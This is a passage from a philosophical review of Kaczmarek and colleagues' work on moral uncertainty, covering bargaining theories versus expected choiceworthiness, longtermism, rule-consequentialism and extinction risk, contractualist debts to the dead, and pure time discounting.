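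This difference matters in the 60–40 version of Procreation, although it is unimportant in the examples Kaczmarek and colleagues use, and they call it unimportant for their purposes. Suppose Jane counts total utilitarianism as two identical theories, each with a credence of 0.3. The utilitarian gain then enters the product twice, and the share for fertility rises from 12% to about 21%, although Jane's moral beliefs haven't changed. If each gain is raised to the power of her credence in that theory, fertility gets about 17% whether she counts utilitarianism as one theory or two. MMT should probably use these exponents, which would leave its distinctive features intact.

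The more important difference is the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so they suggest choosing whichever disagreement point produces sensible verdicts. One candidate is a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the decision equals one's credence in it. Another is a hypothetical outcome that is, according to each theory, as bad as that theory's worst available option.

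Lloyd shows that these candidates support Proportionality only under special conditions. In his example, a banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If each extra dollar adds the same value on both theories, the lottery version of the model gives 60% to health. But if value on the health theory rises only with the square root of the share spent on health, a certain 60% is much better than a 60% chance of everything. The health representative would then accept less than 60% to avoid the lottery, and the model's formula gives her about 50%. Under MMT she already owns 60% and has no reason to give any of it up.

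Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a further objection to using bargaining to justify split donations. If each theory values every dollar equally, a 60–40 split is no better on either theory than tossing a weighted coin for the whole pot. But most people who want to split their donations would be less happy with the coin toss. MMT starts from the split, so it never requires the coin toss, but it doesn't explain why the split is better.

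### Rescaling, fanaticism and demandingness

Because rescaling doesn't affect Nash's solution, MMT needs no intertheoretic comparisons. If every number in CW₂ is multiplied by ten, the product of the gains is also multiplied by ten, so the same option still has the largest product. (The published paper has 30m instead of 3m at this step, but the argument is sound.) With equal credences, MEC also recommends giving everything to nets under the original numbers, but it recommends giving everything to contraception after the rescaling.

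MMT also limits fanaticism. In Lives or Souls, a donor can save a child's life through the Against Malaria Foundation or support the Against Hell Foundation, which claims to save souls from eternal damnation by converting people. She has almost no faith in the religion, but according to its teachings a soul is worth astronomically more than a life. Under MEC, she may have to fund the conversions. Under MMT, the religion's representative owns a tiny share of the money, and that share doesn't grow if the value of a soul is raised.

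Kaczmarek and colleagues also claim that MMT avoids making morality too demanding. In Nets or Wheels, George can spend his savings on his dream car or on saving a child's life. He mostly believes a common-sense view that permits either, but has some credence in Singer's utilitarianism. The common-sense representative is indifferent between the two uses of her share, so George may give everything or only a fraction equal to his credence in Singer's view. If that credence is 0.2 and he has $5,000, he must give at least $1,000.

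This is a moderate answer, but it depends on the representative's indifference. If common-sense morality ranks giving above buying the car, as it does on the view that giving is supererogatory, a representative who shares that ranking will give her share away too. Kaczmarek and Lloyd's complaint about MEC can also be made about MMT, since MMT gives each representative a single ranking.

### Choices that cannot be divided

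Many moral choices involve no money to divide. In Mining Safari, 10 giraffes are trapped in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B. If the decision-maker blocks one shaft, she saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If she uses half the bricks on each shaft, as a literal reading of Proportionality suggests, all the animals die. If she blocks neither, some giraffes and some canaries survive. She divides her credence equally between Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

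| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partially block both | 0 | 0 |

Kaczmarek and colleagues extend MMT to such cases by giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in her theory. The winner decides what to do, but the representatives can make contracts about that decision before the draw. Without a contract, the Singer representative would block B if she won and the Kagan representative would block A, for expected scores of 15 and 7.5. If they agree to block neither, they get 16 and 8. Both gain, so MMT recommends blocking neither shaft.

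On the same table, MEC would block Shaft B, which has an expected score of 12.5 against 12 for blocking neither. However, the table's scores for blocking neither don't quite match the story, in which that option saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries and should score 18 and 9. With those scores, MMT still recommends blocking neither, but so does MEC, by 13.5 to 12.5. The example therefore shows that MMT can find a compromise, but not that MEC fails to.

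The Trolley case is harder because the representatives have nothing to trade and so can't compromise. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless the decision-maker pushes George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. The lottery therefore gives George a 10% chance of being pushed to his death.

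Some philosophers find it absurd that a random draw could make killing George appropriate. One co-author finds randomising here plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they offer an alternative in which the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, but the decision-maker then does whatever had the greatest chance of being selected. In Trolley, she leaves George alone. The co-authors don't choose between the two versions, but they say earlier in the paper that she should not push him, and only the alternative guarantees this.

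The alternative also has a serious problem. When two theories disagree about a choice between two options and have nothing to trade, it always picks the option favoured by the theory with more credence, however much is at stake according to the other. If the decision-maker had 51% credence that pushing George is slightly better and 49% that it is a terrible wrong, she would have to push him. This is the same insensitivity to stakes that makes My Favourite Theory unattractive. The only way to avoid it is to bring other choices into the bargain, so that the representative who cares most about George can offer something in exchange for his life.

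### How much to put into one bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much this can matter. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory. The pairs below give the choiceworthiness of each combination of choices under the two theories, with utilitarianism first.

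| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the two choices together, Nash's solution is to let the two die and fund extinction-risk work. The utilitarian representative gives way on killing, which matters less to her, and the common-sense representative on the money. If Jenny treats the choices separately, neither representative has anything to trade, and a fair coin toss decides each one. The expected score on both theories is then 0 instead of 9, with a one in four chance of the combination that scores −9 on both.

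Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Nobody can plan a whole life as a single decision, and any smaller unit seems arbitrary. MEC avoids this problem here because, if the numbers share a scale, it recommends that Jenny let the two die and fund extinction-risk work whether she takes the choices together or one at a time. This was one reason they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC in 2019. In the 2024 journal version, they treat the comparison as an open question.

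Kaczmarek and colleagues reply with a principle they call decisionism. A theory of appropriate action is meant to help someone who is deciding what to do, so her options are the plans she can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over all four together. No one can decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so she needn't bargain over that. They add that MEC also has a small-worlds problem when it relies on normalisation to compare theories.

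Decisionism is a reasonable way to draw the line, but it makes what is appropriate depend on facts that seem morally irrelevant. If Jenny hears about the $1 million an hour after deciding whether to kill, the trade is no longer possible, so what is appropriate for her differs from what is appropriate for someone with the same moral beliefs who hears about it an hour earlier. It is also unclear how large a plan a person can decide on. Most people could adopt a simple lifelong policy, such as never killing and always donating to extinction-risk work, even though they couldn't plan every detail.

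New evidence can also cause problems for bargains that extend over time. Suppose two representatives agree that the one whose theory has less credence will get her way if some unlikely event happens, and they then learn that the event was likely all along. In online comments, Lloyd accepts that it would be strange for old evidence to bind the decision-maker. He proposes that she follow the contracts the representatives *would* have made with the evidence she has now. Taken literally, this would also cancel sensible agreements about uncertain events, because no representative would take the losing side of a bet if she already knew the result.

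Lloyd has a better answer to the worry that representatives may refuse to pay for moral information. Suppose an oracle will reveal, for a small fee, which of two equally credible theories is true. Jane should obviously pay. But if each representative thinks she has an even chance of losing everything, both may be unwilling to. Lloyd replies that a representative is supposed to be certain of her own theory, so each expects the oracle to confirm it and is willing to contribute.

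### Choosing values under disagreement

MMT's practical implications are clearest for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks. Under MEC, nearly all of a donor's money can go to longtermist causes even if she has only modest credence in longtermism, because so many people could live in the future. Under MMT, a 20% credence gives those causes 20% of her money if no trades are possible. Trades could change that share a great deal. In Jenny's case, the whole $1 million goes to extinction-risk work because the utilitarian representative gives way on killing. A longtermist representative who cares about little except donations could gain much of the budget by giving way on everything else.

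Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, applies bargaining to artificial intelligence, which Kaczmarek and colleagues do not discuss. The question is whose values AI systems should follow. Some writers propose aligning AI with the verdicts of a real or simulated "moral parliament" that votes on behalf of the people affected, and others propose a social version of MEC. Lloyd argues that both can miss attractive compromises, and defends a target based on bargaining instead. A bargain between people needs a different starting point from MMT's, which divides one person's money among theories according to her credences. Those credences cannot settle how much say each person should have over an AI system that affects them all.

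## Human extinction and concern for the future

Rules for moral uncertainty apply to the moral theories a donor already has some credence in, and she may ask why longtermism should be one of them. The most common argument is that if humanity died out soon, a vast number of people who would have had good lives would never exist. Kaczmarek's papers on the future examine how much this argument can justify asking of us, and whether people who reject it still have reason to think extinction wrong.

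### What a code of rules can demand

Kaczmarek's 2017 paper is about rule-consequentialism. Rule-consequentialists judge acts by a code of rules and choose the code by its results, rather than judging each act by its own results as act-consequentialists do. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard 2022) sets out Brad Hooker's version, in which the right code is the one that would produce the most expected wellbeing, with some priority for the worst off, if nearly everyone in each new generation internalised it. Internalising a rule means taking it to heart, and teaching people to do so takes effort. For example, people naturally favour their friends and family, so a rule requiring equal concern for everyone would be very hard to instil.

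Hooker's code contains the usual prohibitions on lying, stealing and killing, along with an overriding requirement to prevent disasters. How bad a disaster must be to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule, so seriously injuring someone requires a worse disaster than breaking a promise. But there is always some disaster to prevent, so this requirement could oblige people to give up everything they have. Hooker replies that the difficulty of teaching everyone so severe a rule limits what the best code can require. Someone who has done her part may refuse to do more, even if this seems mean. He makes an exception when extreme self-sacrifice is the only way to achieve something like saving a significant proportion of humanity.

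Kaczmarek argues that the burden of teaching the rule sets no such limit for existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its prospects. He supposes that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.00001 then adds 10¹⁶ × 0.00001 = 10¹¹, or 100 billion, expected lives. If, for illustration, teaching a harsh rule to a generation of 10 billion people reduced the value of each person's life by a tenth, the loss would be equivalent to a billion lives per generation, and the gain would offset it for a hundred generations. Hooker's exception was for rare emergencies, but existential risk is always present, so on these numbers the exception would constantly override the code's other rules.

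Kaczmarek thinks people can expect to gain from a rule without a limit, however dreadful it sounds to live under, because removing persistent global harms such as hunger would significantly improve humanity's chances of survival. Sending UN inspectors to Iran's nuclear facilities reduces only the nuclear threat, whereas feeding and clothing Iran's poorest people helps them and arguably stabilises the region as well. Hilary Greaves suggested to him that faster development might bring dangerous technologies sooner. He replied that the risk from such technologies depends on how humanity handles their arrival, and that people would handle it better in a world without hunger. But he conceded that people are "problematically clueless" about how particular interventions will shape the far future.

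This concession weakens his reassurance, which depends on aid being among the best ways to reduce the risk. If a dollar spent on pandemic defences does more for survival than a dollar spent on food, the rule will favour the defences and hungry people will have to wait. The complaint about demandingness also remains, because it concerns how much the code requires each donor to give up, and rich donors could lose heavily even if the average person gained.

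Mulgan (2017) likewise found that existing versions of rule utilitarianism did not accommodate the distant future, and proposed asking which moral code people should teach the next generation. The freedom to decide whether to have children has since become a particular difficulty for the theory. Mosquera (2022), in *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations*, argues that very low fertility is a problem for rule-consequentialism because it leads to extinction in the long run. Mulgan (2022), in *From Brad to worse*, tests the same freedom in an "ending world", where extinction is imminent and unavoidable but not immediate. If Kaczmarek is right that the burden of teaching a rule does not limit what the rule can demand when survival is at stake, the best code might require reluctant people to become parents.

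### The claims of merely possible people

In his argument, Kaczmarek counts the good lives that merely possible people would have as a reason to bring them into existence. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism has no obvious place for such a reason. On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, and people can reject a principle only on their own behalf. In 2017, the contractualists Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick both argued that the loss of future lives is not part of what makes extinction wrong. Finneron-Burns reasons that when a principle allows people not to create someone and they don't, nobody bears a burden, because that person never exists.

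Beard and Kaczmarek reply with a distinction from Parfit's last paper. A good life can be good for the person who has it without being better for her than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. They call this an existential benefit, and argue that failing to provide it could be a ground for rejecting a principle, just as imposing a burden is. Finneron-Burns worries that almost every act would then be wrong, because almost everything people do prevents someone from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that contractualists can give existing people's claims priority over claims to existential benefits.

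Frick appeals to the intuition that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. As evidence, he cites John Broome's observation that people who assess road safety ignore the wellbeing of the survivors' future descendants. But as Beard and Kaczmarek point out, people ignore bad lives as well as good ones, and the intuition is meant to cover only good lives. They think a better explanation is that people don't know how road safety will affect those descendants. When people do know how an intervention will affect those not yet born, as with genetic screening, they count the effects.

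Beard and Kaczmarek's reply to Frick is stronger than their reply to Finneron-Burns. They call the failure to create a happy person "a kind of harm", but this doesn't follow from Parfit's distinction. A life can be good for the person who lives it without its absence being bad for anyone. They concede that their arguments could not force a contractualist to change her mind, and claim only that contractualism leaves the question open.

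### Debts to the dead

In their next paper, they try to show that extinction would be wrong even if merely possible people have no claims. Parfit imagined people discovering a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. It is hard to say whom they have wronged, since everyone alive agreed and nobody comes afterwards. According to the No Complainants Claim, an act is wrong only if there is or will be someone whom it wrongs, so they seem to have done nothing wrong.

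Kaczmarek and Beard answer that these people wronged the dead, many of whom gave up life, limb or livelihood for future generations. In their example, Liver Transplant, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, although he doesn't have to and it will shorten his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff's drinking doesn't shorten Michael's life any further, but it makes his sacrifice less worthwhile, which is why Kaczmarek and Beard think it wrongs him.

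They generalise this as the Unfinished Business Account. Suppose someone performs a supererogatory act at great sacrifice to herself, reasonably judging that it will enable a beneficiary to achieve a greater good. If the beneficiary then fails to promote the good her act made possible, he wrongs her. His failure is wrong in one respect, but other considerations can outweigh that. A benefactor cannot oblige anyone to accept a greater sacrifice than her own, and a debt to the past can be decisive only if it broadly fits the beneficiary's long-term interests and idea of a good life.

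These conditions help with some obvious worries, including luck and extortion. Someone whose carelessness happens to benefit posterity has no complaint if posterity wastes the benefit, because she never made the required judgement. If a father ruins his health to pay for a medical degree his son never wanted, the limits allow the son to become a musician instead, although he may still have some reason to use the degree.

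The givers' intentions are harder to deal with. Many people who made sacrifices were thinking of their own children or their own country, and few were thinking of the distant future. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that beneficiaries should respond to the reasons a sacrifice creates rather than to the giver's wishes, so the good can be larger than the giver imagined. But then it is less clear that the giver has a complaint, since a woman who worked herself to exhaustion so that her daughters could go to school, for example, got what she worked for.

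The limits also protect people who don't want to use their bodies to have children, which matters because humanity can survive only if some people have them. But the limits may be too permissive in Parfit's case. A soldier who died at twenty lost perhaps sixty years of life, while a person who has children gives up more than nine hundred if it means forgoing the treatment. Measured in years, no forebear sacrificed enough to oblige her to do so, so everyone may choose the long life. Kaczmarek and Beard could say that declining an unusually long life is a smaller sacrifice than dying young, but they would need some such claim to show that extinction would be wrong all things considered in this case.

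### The exchange with Finneron-Burns

Kaczmarek and Beard originally explained the debt in terms of trust. A person who makes a sacrifice for others entrusts them with getting as much value from it as possible. Finneron-Burns objects that trust requires an agreement, and the living have no agreement with the dead. In her example, someone gives the neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children. She thinks the neighbours betray no trust if they renovate their kitchen instead.

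In their undated draft, Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray a trust, but with adequate justification. Setting up the fund would have required the neighbours to make a sacrifice, and an agent-centred option lets them decline. Kaczmarek and Beard then concede that "trust" may be the wrong word, and say that Liver Transplant is enough to show that some sacrifices give beneficiaries reasons to act.

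Finneron-Burns has the stronger argument here. Without the appeal to trust, much of the argument depends on one case, and Jeff's situation differs from that of people alive today. He presumably accepted the liver knowing what Michael would lose, whereas nobody could have refused what earlier generations left them. Jeff also destroys himself, which may explain some of people's disapproval.

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, also argues that "realising the benefits" of a sacrifice is ambiguous, and considers various points at which a sacrifice might become worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard deny that there is any such point. They hold that worthwhileness comes in degrees and that more is always better. On their view, whether people have an obligation depends on how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without their help, what they would have to give up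 to help, and how well the obligation fits what they are disposed to do anyway.

This removes the ambiguity but leaves it unclear how strong the reason is. Someone who died fighting in 1944 has already helped to benefit several generations, and it is hard to tell how much stronger his complaint would be if those benefits ended in a thousand years rather than two thousand. If longer survival is always better, no amount of it fully discharges the debt. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, gives the phrase a different meaning that avoids this problem. Knutzen argues that extinction would be bad partly because it would cut short valuable projects with a goal, such as the scientific effort to understand nature. Such projects can be completed, at least in principle. Knutzen is sceptical of appeals to past sacrifices, but notes that his own proposal can supplement them.

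Finneron-Burns's other main criticism is that the argument assumes, without support, that existential benefits exist and matter. Kaczmarek and Beard have the stronger case here. They do assume that a good life is good for the person who has it, but most defenders of the No Complainants Claim can accept this. Those defenders deny that failing to create a person wrongs *that person*. On Kaczmarek and Beard's account, the complaint belongs to the dead, and the good of future lives only affects how much they have to complain about.

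Kaczmarek and Beard give two reasons to believe in existential benefits. First, most people think that creating a miserable life harms the person who lives it, so it would be arbitrary to deny that creating a happy life can benefit the person who lives it. Second, people are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped to avert nuclear war during false alarms. Many of these people would never have been born if there had been a war, so they cannot be better off than they would otherwise have been, yet their gratitude seems appropriate. Kaczmarek and Beard mention another possible explanation, that these people are grateful for something that was good but not good for them in particular, but they find it unappealing.

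The exchange also led Kaczmarek and Beard to admit that their original formulation may be too weak, because it covers only sacrifices that the giver expects to produce a *greater* good. If Michael gave up ten years so that Jeff could live for five, Jeff would arguably still wrong him by wasting the liver. They suggest replacing "a greater" good with "some" good, but warn that there might be other complications. One is that the change would worsen the worry about extortion, because even a foolish sacrifice could then bind other people.

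### Why care less about later wellbeing?

A reason to keep humanity going doesn't settle how much future wellbeing should count against present wellbeing. Economists usually begin with a formula based on the work of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the rate at which to discount future consumption, g is the expected growth rate, and η reflects how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which to discount *wellbeing* because it comes later. If growth is 2% a year, η is 1.5 and δ is zero, the discount rate for consumption is 3%, even though everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

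Ramsey called a positive δ "ethically indefensible", and many philosophers agree, but setting it to zero can demand huge sacrifices from people alive now. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of Andreas Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future*, economic models without discounting imply that every generation should save between 50% and 97.5% of its net income. The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment open only to the first generation that would pay a small return to every later one. If there are infinitely many later generations, almost any sacrifice by the first is worthwhile, which Arrow thought an unacceptable strain.

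Beard and Kaczmarek defend a positive δ without claiming that present wellbeing is intrinsically more valuable. They compare it to a parent's special concern for her own child, which doesn't imply that her child's wellbeing is worth more than a stranger's. They begin with four existing arguments for discounting:

- Later generations will probably be richer, so fairness favours the present.
- People have stronger ties to those closer to them in time.
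- Future people may never exist. The economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% a year to reflect the background risk of extinction.
- Lloyd argues that people have special duties to those who can influence many of the same events, and contemporaries share more of these than people living at different times.

The obvious objection is that none of these four arguments is really about time. If the poor of the next century will be worse off than today's rich, fairness seems to require helping them, however late they are born. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the rich of the next century will be better placed to help. They accept that each argument, taken separately, might support discounting for something other than time. But they think all four arise because people can affect the future and not the past.

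They illustrate this with a mining disaster. Injured miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, and a narrow tunnel allows people to pass only from A to B. You are in A and can help one miner in either shaft. Only people in A can help the miners trapped there, but people in either shaft can help those trapped in B. If everyone who could help cared equally about all the trapped miners, those in B would receive more care in total. Beard and Kaczmarek think everyone should receive equal concern, so they conclude that people in A should give priority to those in A, and similarly that people alive today should give priority to one another.

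This argument is ingenious, but it depends on the helpers in B actually helping. Beard and Kaczmarek credit Orri Stefánsson and Theron Pummer with raising this problem. If a crystal ball showed that future people would neglect those in need, would people today still have more reason to help their contemporaries? Beard and Kaczmarek call this an important challenge and leave it for future work. The argument also does not show how large δ should be, or why concern should keep falling at a steady rate.

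In another of Beard and Kaczmarek's cases, a miner climbing out of a collapsed shaft passes many trapped colleagues whom she could help more easily than people on the surface could. They think it would be unfair to leave the whole job to her merely because she is well placed to do it. Similarly, people alive today shouldn't have to do everything for the future just because early investments have longer to grow. They suggest that it is fair to expect a sacrifice when the future benefits exceed it by more than the long-term interest rate. This test is usable but questionable, because interest rates reflect the preferences of people who are alive to save and borrow, not those of future people.

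### Discounting and existential risk

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that a positive δ need not undermine efforts to prevent extinction. They accept that it weakens the obligation somewhat, but call the reduction "relatively small and unimportant". They give no calculation, and the reduction seems large if we use Kaczmarek's earlier numbers. If 10 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a hundred years, 10¹⁶ lives will take 100 million years. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, those lives together count for about as much as 100 billion lives today. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.00001 is then worth about a million lives, compared with 100 billion without discounting.

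Saving a million lives is still an enormous benefit from so small a change in risk, so the case for reducing the risk remains strong. But discounting has made the benefit 100,000 times smaller. It would no longer outweigh the burden of the harsh rule imagined earlier, which was equivalent to a billion lives per generation. A positive δ could therefore restore the limit on demands that Kaczmarek's 2017 paper removed.

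Their comparison of preventing extinction with other ways of helping the future is more convincing. Nick Bostrom has argued that delays in colonising space waste astronomical amounts of possible wellbeing. Discounting reduces the value of a slightly better world 100,000 years from now to almost nothing. Preventing extinction this century keeps much more of its value because it also protects people who will live in the next few hundred years. Someone who discounts the future therefore has more reason than someone who doesn't to prioritise survival over distant improvements.

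The mineshaft case suggests a further reason to treat extinction differently. People in A should favour one another because those in B have other potential helpers. But if humanity dies out this century, no one will be left to put things right later, so in this respect future people depend entirely on those alive now, just as the miners in A depend on others in A. Beard and Kaczmarek could not force contractualists to agree on whether this gives future people a claim to help, given that they would never exist without it.
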